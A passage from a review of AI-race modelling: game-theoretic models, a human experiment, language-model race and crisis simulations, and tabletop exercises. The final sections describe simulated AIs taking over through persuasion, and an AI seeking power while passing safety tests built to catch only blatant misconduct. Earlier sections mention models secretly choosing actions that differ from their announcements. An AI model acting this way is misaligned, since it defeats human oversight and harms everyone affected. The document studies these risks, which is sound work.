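| Risk above which copying favours always safe over always unsafe | 78% | 64% |
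| Risk above which copying favours conditionally safe over always unsafe | 78% | 25% |

In a short race with a risk between 33 and 78 percent, developers end up unsafe although they would all earn more if they were safe. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone and think safety regulation is needed there. In a long race with a risk between 25 and 50 percent, conditionally safe developers can instead displace unsafe ones, even though an unsafe population would earn more.

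At a 60 percent risk, the formulas give conditionally safe developers the advantage once the race is longer than about 2,900 rounds, the point at which the prize is worth about 3.5 a round. For this result, a modeller therefore doesn't need the exact race length, only whether the prize is much larger or much smaller than the revenue developers earn during the race.

Some other details matter in only one kind of race. In a short race, being found out changes little, because an unsafe developer loses some revenue but stays in the lead. Sharing the setback with the safe rival makes no difference either, because a safe developer that has lost the race has almost nothing left to lose. In a long race, a shared setback makes unsafe development more common. Adding competitors enlarges the dilemma zone in both kinds of race. With five developers in a short race, the zone's upper limit rises from 78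 to 94 percent, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe developer, which then wins.

Two assumptions about payoffs affect these limits more than their prominence in the paper suggests. The first is that Han and colleagues average payoffs per round, so a prize won in 67 rounds counts for about 1.5 times as much as the same prize won in 100. This makes sense if the winner can move straight on to another race of equal value. If the prize can be won only once and its date doesn't matter, total payoffs are the better measure. Using total payoffs, the dilemma zone in the short race runs from a risk below 1 percent to about 66 percent, and there is almost no level of risk at which unsafe development is better for the developers as a group.

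The other concerns retaliation. A conditionally safe developer with an unsafe rival acts unsafely in every round after the first, but its payoff in the model doesn't include the risk of a setback. If it faced the same risk as other unsafe developers, the 25 percent limit in the long race would rise to 50 percent. Conditionally safe developers would then have the advantage only where safety also gives everyone a higher payoff.

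All of these comparisons count only what developers earn. When the model favours unsafe development, it takes no account of harm to anyone else.

### Unequal networks

In a real industry, some companies have many more competitors than others. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020; journal version 2022) puts the same race on networks, where developers race against and copy only those they are linked to. It uses only the always-safe and always-unsafe strategies.

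On a square grid, the results were almost the same as when everyone could meet everyone, whether each developer had four neighbours or eight. The results changed on scale-free networks of 1,000 developers, in which most developers have few links and a few hubs have very many, with an average of four each. Unsafe development became less common in short races, especially when a developer's rivals also tended to be rivals of each other. The dilemma zone shrank but didn't disappear, and the network hardly reduced unsafe development at the lower risks within that zone.

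This is probably because a developer's payoffs from all its races are added together. With the payoffs in the first table, a hub with 40 safe rivals earns 2,040 a round if it is safe. A developer with four links can earn at most 244, so the hub's neighbours tend to copy it whether it is safe or unsafe. A safe hub keeps its advantage when they do, but an unsafe hub's payoff falls to about 1,230 because its neighbours become unsafe too.

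When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's payoff by its number of links, the results were nearly the same as without a network. So an unequal network changes the result only if developers with more competitors also earn more in total and others copy them. A modeller who leaves out the network should check whether both conditions hold in the industry being modelled.

In long races, the networks removed most of the need to encourage risk-taking, but they also sometimes let unsafe development persist at risk levels where safety would have been better for everyone.

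The policy conclusion changed more than the basic pattern. Cimpeanu and colleagues made some developers permanently safe, starting with the hubs, the developers with the most links. In short races, converting the hubs sharply reduced unsafe development among the rest. In long races, converting the single largest hub was usually enough to make all 1,000 developers safe, even where this lowered their earnings. When everyone could meet everyone, permanently safe developers had very little influence. A regulator who relied on that simpler model would therefore see no reason to start with the best-connected companies.

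This applies less clearly to the companies closest to superhuman AI. There are only a few of them, and nearly all compete with each other, which is closer to the case without a network. The hub effect depends on many smaller developers copying the large ones.

### People play the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, released in July 2026, reports an experiment in which people recruited online played a version of this game. Of the 471 who signed up, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs. They received £2 for taking part and a bonus of up to £5. The prize for winning the race was £2. Apart from its effect on the race, a single unsafe move earned a player less than 3 pence more than a safe one.

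A safe move took a player forward one step and an unsafe move one and a half. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The instructions gave the average length as 10 rounds, but this rule gives 9, an error the paper acknowledges. The actual average was 9.6. At the end, a setback could wipe out everything the winner had earned in the race, including the prize. The maximum setback risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, and a player faced the maximum only after choosing unsafe in every round.

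Unlike in Han and colleagues' race, unsafe moves do not make this race end sooner. As a result, two players who are always safe earn more than two who are always unsafe when the maximum risk is above 13 percent, compared with 33 percent in the original short race.

The researchers' main prediction, registered in advance, was that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but players chose the unsafe move 56 percent of the time in both groups. The players' willingness to take risks, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, did not predict their moves either.

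The researchers added the 10 percent group later, after seeing that people did not behave as their model predicted. Its players chose unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from each of the other groups is only just significant (*p* = 0.049 after correction for three comparisons). It is not significant in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk, and allow for players in a pair influencing each other. The groups also played on different dates, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The evidence that risk affected behaviour is therefore weak.

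### The rival's last move and falling behind

The clearest pattern was that players responded to their rivals. In the fullest regression, a player who was safe in the last round and would now choose unsafe 50 percent of the time if the rival had also been safe would do so about 65 percent of the time if the rival had been unsafe (*p* = 0.002).

The effect is smaller in the type of analysis that the researchers had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline rate of unsafe play. There the same player would go from 50 to 57 percent, and the result narrowly misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). If one reckless player makes both players reckless for the rest of the game, the pair's baseline may absorb some of that influence. In the registered analysis, people were also less likely to choose unsafe if they had just done so, while the main analysis shows no clear effect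 of a player's own last move.

The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. Whether being ahead makes players safer depends on what both of them did in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients of the fullest regression gives these estimates:

| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe move for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both safe | −26% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | −7% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | +19% |
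| Both unsafe | +23% |

The first estimate fits the idea that people take risks when they fall behind and relax when they are ahead. It is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and not significant when the regression leaves out the player's first move (*p* = 0.11). After making an unsafe move, players who were ahead seem to have been more likely to make another. In simpler regressions that estimate a single effect of position for all situations, being ahead goes with slightly more unsafe play, though not significantly.

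The effect of race position is hard to study in this game because players get ahead by choosing unsafe. Reckless players therefore tend to lead, which could hide a real tendency to take risks when behind. An experiment could avoid this by giving one player a random head start. The analyses of rivals' moves and race position were also exploratory, because the researchers chose them after their registered predictions had failed.

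### Whether the missing strategies change the prediction

In Cimpeanu and colleagues' model, developers never respond to a rival's moves. Han and colleagues' model includes conditional developers, who do respond but always start safe. In the experiment, many people started unsafe and then responded to their rival, so the researchers built an evolutionary model with a fourth strategy, which starts unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

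Adding the conditional strategies changes the explanation more than it changes the predicted rate. The table compares the models when developers nearly always copy whoever earns more. The two-strategy predictions follow from the paper's payoffs.

| Maximum risk | Always safe and always unsafe only | With both conditional strategies | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nearly all unsafe | Nearly all unsafe | 64% unsafe |
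| 60% | Nearly all unsafe | Mostly unsafe | 56% unsafe |
| 90% | Nearly all safe | Nearly all safe | 56% unsafe |

At a maximum risk of 60 percent, the unsafe play in the larger model comes from developers who start unsafe and copy each other. Two such developers are unsafe in every round, just like two who are always unsafe. At 90 percent, conditionally safe developers take over, and two of them are always safe. The conditional strategies move the point at which the population turns safe from a maximum risk of about 66 percent to just above 60 percent. The two models predict opposite behaviour only for risks in that range.

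Neither model comes close to the human rates. To improve the fit, the researchers made copying much less reliable by lowering *β* from 2 to 0.01. At that value, a developer who sees a rival earn 20 more units copies the rival only 55 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from a coin toss. With this much noise, many sets of strategies would produce a mixture of safe and unsafe play, so the better fit is weak evidence for these four strategies in particular.

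The researchers did not add a strategy that responds directly to falling behind, but they treat the two conditional strategies as rough substitutes for one. If nobody makes mistakes, a player who is unsafe only when behind makes the same moves as a conditionally safe player, both against all four strategies and against others who follow the same rule.

When players make mistakes, the choice between the two rules can greatly change the predicted rate of unsafe moves. Suppose two conditionally safe players are both playing safe, and one makes a single unsafe move by accident. The other copies it in the next round, while the first copies the other's safe move. They take turns being unsafe until another mistake or the end of the game, so half of their moves are unsafe. If both players are instead unsafe only when behind, the one who has fallen behind makes one unsafe move and draws level, and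 both return to playing safe.

The choice also affects the predicted benefit of a policy. If players copy each other's unsafe moves, preventing one can prevent a series of them. A model with only fixed strategies leaves out this effect, so it would understate what an inspector or a hotline between competitors could achieve.

### How far the experiment applies

Someone who races for £2 over 20 minutes may not behave like a chief executive with a company at stake, or like a government. The players were members of the public with an average age of 28, and each decided alone. Higher stakes could make people more careful or make losing harder to accept, but the experiment did not vary the stakes.

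Every player also had exactly one rival throughout, so the experiment cannot show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition, or what effect a third competitor would have. *Humans Are More Diverse* extends the game to five players, but they are language models.

The private setback probably limits the results most, because a player who loses the race avoids it. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a conditionally safe player stays half a step behind and so never faces the setback. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, this strategy earns 16.6 units on average, compared with 6.8 for matching the rival from the start. The model's safe outcome at that risk depends partly on this protection for the loser. Losing the race would offer no protection in a catastrophe that harms everyone, as in Gan's model.

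## Races played by language models

A language model such as GPT or Claude can take a person's place in a simulated race. A program sends the model a description of the situation, called a prompt, the model replies with a move, and the program calculates the consequences. This is much cheaper than bringing people together. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models produced about 780,000 words of reasoning, three times as long as the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

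A designer can also run the same race hundreds of times and change one thing between runs. A model can start every run with no memory of the last, unlike people, who know what to expect after playing once.

If a hundred runs of a simulation end the same way, that is good evidence of what the model does with that prompt, but not of what a chief executive or a government would do. Some simulations are meant to test how the model itself would decide, because companies and armed forces may hand real decisions to AI systems. Even then, the results apply only to the version tested.

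### Whether the model can follow the race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, released in August 2026, uses the race game from the experiment with people, in which unsafe moves are faster but can leave the winner with nothing. Before interpreting any moves, the researchers tested whether a model could follow the game. They put 41 questions in several wordings to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, and collected 685 answers.

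| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Score a finished race | 53% |
| Work out the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

The program keeps the score, so a model's races can look normal even if the model no longer correctly tracks who is ahead or how much risk it has built up.

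Accuracy was 52 percent when the model had to do its own arithmetic and 76 percent when the question included a verified calculation. Reversing the order of the answers made no difference in any of the seven pairs tested. Rewording changed the answer in 12 of 41 pairs, but it affected whether the answer was correct in only three of them.

The researchers did not give this test to the newer models that they compared with people. Claude Opus 5, a far more capable model from 2026, can probably keep track of a nine-round race, but the researchers did not test this. The table is therefore weak evidence that current models would fail, though it is a good reason to test comprehension before every such simulation.

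### The same game described differently

The researchers also changed the description of the race without changing its rules, apparently using the same small model. In one test, they added a table of the earnings, progress and added risk from each combination of moves. The share of unsafe moves rose from 52 percent in 30 races without the table to 61 percent in 30 races with it. The margins of error overlap, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Average earnings hardly changed, so the table did not help the model play better.

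Only 3 percent of first moves differed between the two versions. Most of the difference appeared later, because one changed move alters both companies' positions and therefore the next prompt. A test of isolated decisions would miss this later difference.

In another test, the researchers told the race as eight different stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The largest difference between a story and a plain version was 34 percentage points, but the story affected play only when P stood for the safe move. The letters have no meaning in the game, so this looks like an accident of how the model processes text. The model also failed the comprehension test for this version, updating the state correctly only 12.5 percent of the time. The researchers did not fully separate the effect of the letters from the effects of other differences between runs.

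*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on newer models. It tested 15 models on 1,535 short dilemmas. In one, two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each dilemma is a single decision, and the model usually plays both sides.

Many of the dilemmas are prisoner's dilemmas, like the one in Abraham and colleagues' model. Others are games of Chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way but would rather give way itself than crash. Adding numerical payoffs to these stories reduced the share of choices that were best for the two sides combined by an average of 10.6 percentage points. When given only the payoffs, without a story, the models made the self-interested choice in 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas.

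A designer who replaces a story with a payoff table will therefore tend to get results closer to those of game theory. But the table isn't neutral, because real decision-makers know what the numbers stand for. A story about autonomous weapons includes deaths and public anger that a payoff of −8 does not convey. However, a story may also hint at the answer a well-behaved model should give. Cobben and colleagues found almost no signs in the models' written reasoning that the models had recognised a test and changed their behaviour, but this check misses anything a model does not write down.

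The order of the options can also affect whether models coordinate. In games where both sides only need to pick the same option, models often choose the one listed first, so two copies of a model can agree by accident. Shuffling the options reduced successful coordination by 10.5 percentage points from a baseline of 85 percent, though the drop was only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In a simulated race, two companies could likewise reach an agreement because of how the options were ordered.

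The choice of model had a larger effect than any of these changes. In the prisoner's dilemmas, Grok 4.1 Fast cooperated 2 percent of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 98 percent.

### Seven models compared with people

*Humans Are More Diverse* compares seven language models with 340 players from the human experiment. Each language model supplied 60 player records from two-player races. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each group to predict a player's next move from the player's last move, the rival's last move, the gap between them, the level of risk and the round. The last column of the table shows how much of the prediction depended on the rival's last move.

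| Player | Unsafe moves in rounds 1 to 5 | Weight of the rival's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73% to 83% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano makes almost as many unsafe moves as people do, but its choices hardly depend on its rival's last move. Claude Sonnet 5's choices depend on that move about as much as people's do, but it makes fewer than half as many unsafe moves. A designer estimating the total amount of unsafe development might pick GPT-5.4-nano, because its average is close to the human one. It would be a poor choice for testing a hotline meant to stop companies from retaliating against each other.

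The figure for Claude Opus 5 is misleading. Both copies of the model chose the unsafe option in nearly every low-risk decision and almost never at high risk, so each copy's last move would have predicted the other's next move even if neither responded to the other. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk more like the evolutionary model than like the human players.

The models also vary less than people. A clustering program sorted the first five rounds of play into 11 common patterns. The human players showed all 11, while all of Claude Opus 5's records fell into two and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. If one model plays every company, the simulated industry loses most of the variety found among people, and more runs won't restore it.

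A sentence about a company's character can override most of this. The researchers gave seven models, including two outside the main comparison, personas at six levels from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Switching from the most cautious persona to the most risk-taking one raised the share of unsafe moves by 51 to 98 percentage points. In contrast, people's own attitude to risk did not predict how they played. A designer who describes a chief executive as bold to make the race more realistic may therefore be determining the result with that description.

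### Races with three to five models

Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano played in larger groups, with ten races for each combination of model, group size and level of risk.

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% unsafe | 27% unsafe | 22% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% unsafe | 87% unsafe | 84% unsafe |

Neither model's rate of unsafe moves rises steadily as players are added. About 55 percent of GPT-5.4-nano's moves in two-player races were unsafe, so a third player seems to make a large difference. However, the larger races also had longer prompts and different payoffs. The payoffs are probably not the main reason, because under the game's formulas an unsafe move earns 1.2 to 1.4 units more than a safe one in the same round, whatever the number of players. The increase could come from stronger competition for the prize or from the change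 in prompt.

The effect of being ahead also depended on the persona. Without one, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last. With a persona that favoured risk, the figures were 63 and 50 percent. As in the human experiment, this may only show that reckless players tend to lead.

### Models and people in crisis games

The people in the race experiment were members of the public. The best comparison with experts is an older study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), in which 214 national security experts in 48 teams played a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The study compared these teams with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations out of date. In each simulated game, a single model wrote a whole team's conversation and then chose from the same 21 actions as the human teams. There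 were 80 simulated games for each version of the set-up.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions at rates with no statistically significant difference from the experts' rates. The same was true of GPT-4 for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9, so the more capable models were not closer to the experts. The models were better at reproducing which facts affected the experts' choices. China's behaviour affected the choices of the experts and all three models. The accuracy of a new AI weapon had no detectable effect on any of them, and the crew's training affected only GPT-3.5. This gives some support to using models to find out which factors change a decision, even where their decisions differ from the experts'.

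In the same crisis, longer simulated conversations led to more aggressive choices. This brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but tended to make GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts. All three models also chose more actions after longer conversations, which took them further from the experts. The simulated team members rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to discuss their differences.

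Describing everyone on the team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference with older models, but personas had a huge effect with the newer models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Newer models may follow such descriptions more closely. The difference in tasks may also matter, since each of the newer models played one company, while the older ones wrote a conversation among six people. Either way, a designer can't assume that a detail that had no effect on one model will have none on another.

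Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, used newer models but compared them with students rather than experts. Groups of students played countries or organisations in four scenarios, including a dispute over the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. Six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ChatGPT 5.2, chose from the same lists of actions. The models matched the students' choices in 25 to 54 percent of decisions in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. The second-round results were no better than random choice, which would produce agreement of 17 to 33 percent because each list had three to six options.

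The study's design may explain much of the decline. The students heard and discussed the results of the first round before they chose again, but a model given the published prompt has to choose for both rounds in one reply. It also has to decide for every country, so no model faced an opponent. The wildfire scenario, where agreement was highest, had only one round, so it raised only the first-round figure. The study compares the models with a single human choice for each decision, so it can't show how often two groups of students would have agreed.

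### Deadlines, accidents and memory

In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, two language models play against each other. Each turn, they assess the situation, predict the opponent's move, announce an intention and then secretly choose an action, which need not match the announcement. The 30 options range from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The results show how much a scenario's rules can affect which model wins, but they cannot show whether models behave like human leaders, because no humans played.

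Some scenarios had a deadline and others were open-ended, lasting up to 40 turns. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Claude Sonnet 4 won all six open-ended games and only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games, a split this lopsided would occur about 6 percent of the time. The games with deadlines also had their own scenarios, such as a fight for a regime's survival, so the time limit may not be the only cause. Still, if a designer ends an AI race after a fixed number of turns and tells the players, the losing player has a reason to gamble at the end, because nobody can respond to the final move.

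The games also included random accidents, which replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times in the tournament, and two of those cases were accidents in which GPT-5.2 had chosen a severe but less extreme action. An estimate of the frequency of nuclear war based on these games would therefore largely reflect the accident rule.

The models' memory of earlier turns fades, except for major betrayals. In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly acted with restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini 3 Flash had predicted a conventional attack, citing its opponent's record of not following through. Fading memory may have affected such predictions, but Payne did not run the same games with full memory.

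*Humans Are More Diverse* also limits memory. Its prompt gives the current state of the race and only the previous round's moves. A model might be able to calculate from a rival's progress how many unsafe moves the rival has made, but not when. It could not distinguish a rival that was reckless early and then played safely from one that alternates between safe and unsafe moves. This suits strategies that copy the last move but makes longer-term trust harder to simulate.

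### Scores and messages

In one simulation built in 2026, Claude plays Anthropic, GPT plays OpenAI, Gemini plays Google DeepMind and DeepSeek's model plays DeepSeek. There is no particular reason to expect a model to make the same choices as the executives of the company that trained it, even though this setup sounds realistic.

Each turn represents a year. The companies have computing power, capital and influence, and can take up to two actions, such as buying chips, lobbying their government or damaging a rival's reputation. Juries of three models, one each from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, check the proposed moves, score the results and update the attitudes of the American and Chinese governments.

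A company's score combines a formula with the jury's rating of its behaviour. The designers report that the weights of these two parts heavily influenced the outcome. More weight on the formula favoured buying chips and investing, while more weight on the jury's rating favoured honest messages and restraint. This is expected if the players knew the weights, because they could aim for whatever counted most towards the score. Changing the weights can also change the final scores even if every move stays the same, so a designer should compare the moves as well.

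Runs in which the companies exchanged messages had higher scores for global prosperity, which is weak evidence that communication makes a race safer. The runs lasted only three turns, and although the designers did dozens of them, they did no statistical analysis. Language models assign the prosperity score, and they might reward friendly messages even if the companies race just as hard. All the players but DeepSeek also have a juror from their own model family.

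Earlier juries with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash made arithmetic mistakes when enforcing limits on resources, and the designers replaced them with newer models. A larger problem is that none of the seven available actions is safety research, and no action can cause a catastrophe. The simulation can show how companies compete for resources and influence, but not how much safety they give up to stay ahead.

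Cobben and colleagues ran a more controlled test of communication. They gave six models their dilemmas with added text about an exchange of messages. On average, the models made more choices that benefited both sides. But in Chicken, crashes rose from 6 percent to 26 percent with messages and to 38 percent with contracts. Models that learned the other side would give way often went straight ahead. An AI race resembles Chicken if each company would rather come second than have everyone race at full speed. In such a race, a promise to slow down could encourage a rival to speed up.

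### Which changes in presentation matter

Changing the wording, labels, order of options or displayed arithmetic does not change the game. A player who understood the game perfectly would ignore these changes, so any effect they have is an error for the designer to measure. Among the newer models, adding payoffs or shuffling the options changed results by about 10 percentage points on average. If a policy appears to reduce unsafe moves by 5 points, the prompt could therefore be the cause. The result is credible only if it holds under several wordings and with several models.

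Scoring, memory and messages affect what the players want or know, so they can change the outcome even when the number of companies, their chips and the danger all stay the same. The designer has to decide which setting is closest to the real race, because averaging over several settings would not remove an error in these features. For example, the designer has to judge whether a company's managers would remember a broken promise from three years earlier. The evidence is weakest for memory, since none of these studies varied it while keeping everything else fixed.

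## Tabletop exercises with human role-players

The language models described above mostly chose their moves from a list, but human players can propose moves the designer never thought of, and a facilitator then decides what happens. Tabletop exercises are therefore good at revealing factors that other simulations leave out, but worse at measuring how much each factor matters, because a game takes hours and no two games go the same way.

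### How Intelligence Rising works

Intelligence Rising grew out of the role-play that Avin and colleagues described in 2020. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games over four years.

As in the 2020 version, four teams compete to develop advanced AI. Each turn, a team decides what to do in public and what to do in secret. For example, a government might publicly propose a treaty and secretly order its spies to break into a laboratory. The other teams can respond only to the proposal unless they find out about the break-in.

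The game keeps the earlier version's technology tree but heavily simplifies most of the world. Abstract scores represent each team's power, so the game can include military threats and trade wars without modeling armies or economies. Dice determine whether uncertain actions succeed, and the facilitator decides the consequences of anything the rules don't cover.

The dice can easily hide the effect of other details. Suppose a team rolls one die for each unit of research talent and needs at least one six to make an advance. A team with six dice succeeds 67 percent of the time, and a team with three dice succeeds 42 percent of the time. In 14 percent of turns, the weaker team makes the advance and the stronger one doesn't. If that advance leads straight to a very powerful AI, one lucky roll decides the game. A designer who changed some other detail before that game could mistake the luck for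 an effect of the change.

### What changed the endings in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues had written forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so their account of the other 26 presumably relies more on memory. Facilitators are likely to remember a stolen AI model better than a game in which nobody stole anything. Some of the players were paying clients. The article lists 22 paid games and 17 free ones, which add up to 39, but it gives the total as 38.

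| Feature of the game | What the facilitators saw |
|---|---|
| Crisis over Taiwan | Important, but usually didn't decide the ending |
| Disrupted chip supply | Slowed AI without stopping it |
| Actors beyond the four teams | Rarely changed the outcome |
| Playing online or in person | Similar narratives |
| Elections | Often changed the course of the game |
| Theft of model weights | Often changed the course of the game |
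| Attack by the team in second place | Often changed the course of the game |

A crisis in Taiwan usually left the ending unchanged, even though factories there make most of the world's most advanced chips. Gan's equations suggest a reason. Suppose the supply of new chips stops completely during his 18-month takeoff, and the companies keep using the chips they have. The takeoff lasts about 32 months if the supply stops on the first day, and about 21 months if it stops after 9 months. If it stops after 15 months, the delay is only about a week, because by then the companies already own most of the chips they would have used.

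Losing existing chips causes a longer delay. If a war also destroyed 90 percent of the companies' computing power after 9 months, the takeoff would last about 46 months. Gan's model cannot represent research stopping, so it supports the facilitators' account only on the size of the delay. A delay can also change the ending if it gives a rival time to catch up or safety researchers time to finish their work, and a designer who leaves out Taiwan assumes that it would do neither.

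In one of the AI Futures Project's exercises, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power, which made Taiwan more important. If computing power doubles every six months, a month's production adds about 12 percent to the world's stock. If strikes destroy 80 percent of the stock, the same production adds about 61 percent to what is left. One player thought a new, much more efficient AI design that needed a different kind of chip could have a similar effect without a war.

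Elections probably changed the course of Intelligence Rising because a new government can abandon its predecessor's policy on AI. Longer races are more likely to include an election. A game that covers at least four years, like the 2020 version, always includes an American presidential election. An 18-month takeoff that starts at a random time has a 38 percent chance of including one, and a 9-month takeoff has a 19 percent chance. A designer who simulates a short takeoff can often leave elections out, but first has to check whether one falls within the simulated period.

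Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI, and a team that steals them can catch up without doing the research. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, such a theft can greatly increase the risk of disaster. When everyone's capability is public and enmity is 0.25, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can choose a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent risk. If a theft halves the lead before the teams choose, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.4 to stay in front, and the risk rises to 60 percent. At maximum enmity, the same theft raises the risk only from 80 to 90 percent, because the leader was already taking few precautions.

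In the game-theory models described earlier, a trailing competitor can speed up, cut its precautions or wait, but it cannot attack the leader's data centres. Players of Intelligence Rising could, and their attacks often changed the course of the game. An attack might make the race more dangerous by shrinking the lead, or safer by delaying everyone while safety research continues, so it is hard to tell whether a model without attacks makes the race look too safe or too dangerous.

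Extra actors rarely changed the outcome, which is reassuring for anyone who simulates the race with a few players, but this finding shouldn't be applied to every newcomer. In the main version of Gan's model, a fourth company makes the other three race much harder because it competes for the same prize. An actor who can only advise the existing teams would probably change much less.

Online and in-person games produced similar narratives, which suggests that designers can choose whichever format is cheaper. But narratives can be similar even when events occur at different frequencies. For example, both formats could produce stories about broken treaties even if treaties broke twice as often in one of them.

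Computing power was contentious enough to get its own set of rules in the game. The division of chips between teams affects who is ahead, even if disrupting the supply for every team mostly changes the timing of AI progress and doesn't stop it. The rules may also have a practical purpose. Players who work on AI know how much it depends on chips, and they may spend the session arguing with the facilitator if they think the game gets this wrong. A detail can therefore be worth including for the players' sake even if it doesn't change the outcome.

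### A cautious government in Washington or Beijing

One person has played in two AI Futures Project exercises that gave the cautious role to different governments. In the first, the American leadership was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. In the second, which the AIs won easily, the Chinese government had these qualities instead, and it considered both an existential catastrophe and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The other players, who represented AI companies, Europe and people working on AI safety, behaved as they expected their real counterparts to.

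The player attributed the difference to bargaining power. An American government that proposes a pause is ahead in the race, so China gains from almost any agreement that gives it a share of the future. In the first game, China made a counterproposal but couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support it, because they were afraid to oppose the United States. A Chinese government that proposes a pause has much less to offer.

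For example, suppose that without an agreement the United States has an 80 percent chance of beating China, and that there is a 30 percent chance that AIs take over, whoever is ahead. The United States then expects 56 percent of the value of the future and China 14 percent. A completely safe pause would save the remaining 30 percent, which the two governments could divide.

If the American government doesn't believe in the danger, it expects 80 percent without an agreement and will accept nothing less, so China can get at most 20 percent. That is still better for China than 14 percent, but China would have to accept American dominance, which the Chinese government in the exercise had ruled out. A simulation that includes both governments' resources but not their leaders' beliefs would miss why the agreement fails in this example.

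The second exercise started about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to improve its position. The starting date can determine whether a policy of catching up looks hopeless. Suppose the United States has five times as much computing power as China, and that American computing power doubles every six months and Chinese computing power every three. China would catch up after about 14 months, which is too late in a nine-month game but early enough in one that starts 18 months before superintelligence.

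Daniel Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly, for example by pressing harder for a deal early. If he is right, the players' choices explain part of the result, and China's position may have been less hopeless than the ending suggests. Another group would have to play the same scenario to find out.

The two games may also have differed in ways unrelated to governments. In these exercises, the person playing the AI draws its goals at random from a range of good, bad and mixed goals. In the second game, the AI sought power within some ethical limits. The American companies missed this because their safety tests mainly checked for blatant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided. An AI with better goals might have let a weak agreement succeed.

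Even if the leaders' character made no difference and each side won half of all games, two games would produce these particular winners a quarter of the time. The bargaining-power explanation is plausible and deserves more weight than the result of one win each.

The AIs' persuasiveness also affected the second game. The player concluded that AIs could take over early, while they were very persuasive but not yet superhumanly so. Beyond a certain level of capability, every important person needed an AI adviser, and the AIs could use any conflict between people to advance their own goals. An AI that followed its written instructions could still become dangerous by persuading people to rewrite them.

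One player wasn't sure that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the exercise. A player in another exercise found that the course of events depended heavily on when abilities such as superhuman persuasion emerged. A designer who represents AI progress with a single capability score has to decide at what score AIs gain this ability, and two designers who agree about everything else could get different endings by choosing different scores.

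### Millions of AIs or a handful of factions

The second exercise also led to an argument about how many AIs a simulation needs. A reader of the player's account expected future AIs to get their goals mostly from the software around them and from the system prompt, the standing instructions an AI receives before it starts work. On this view, training mainly limits what an AI will do. Thousands or millions of AIs running on the same model could therefore be equally intelligent but have different goals. The reader thought that a game with one to four system prompts reduced this variety too much, and wanted a more decentralised version.

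One of the exercise's organisers replied that the imagined world was about as decentralised as the reader expected, with a huge number of AI factions that had similar ability but very unequal computing power. The AIs in OpenAI's data centres had nearly identical system prompts and worked together towards OpenAI's goals. They made up 20 percent of all AIs at the start, and at one point slightly more than half. Because the five largest factions held about 90 percent of the resources, the organiser thought it reasonable to follow one to four factions, plus many minor AIs that could cause trouble or raise warnings but had little power.

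The player added that the game had tried to represent the public's AIs. During one phase, the public did not have access to the best model, and a single AI with nearly half of the world's computing power was far ahead of the rest. During another phase, the public had access to the best models. The public's AIs didn't change the outcome much, but the player conceded that they could have if there had been a pause. The player also accepted that no game can list millions of separate goals.

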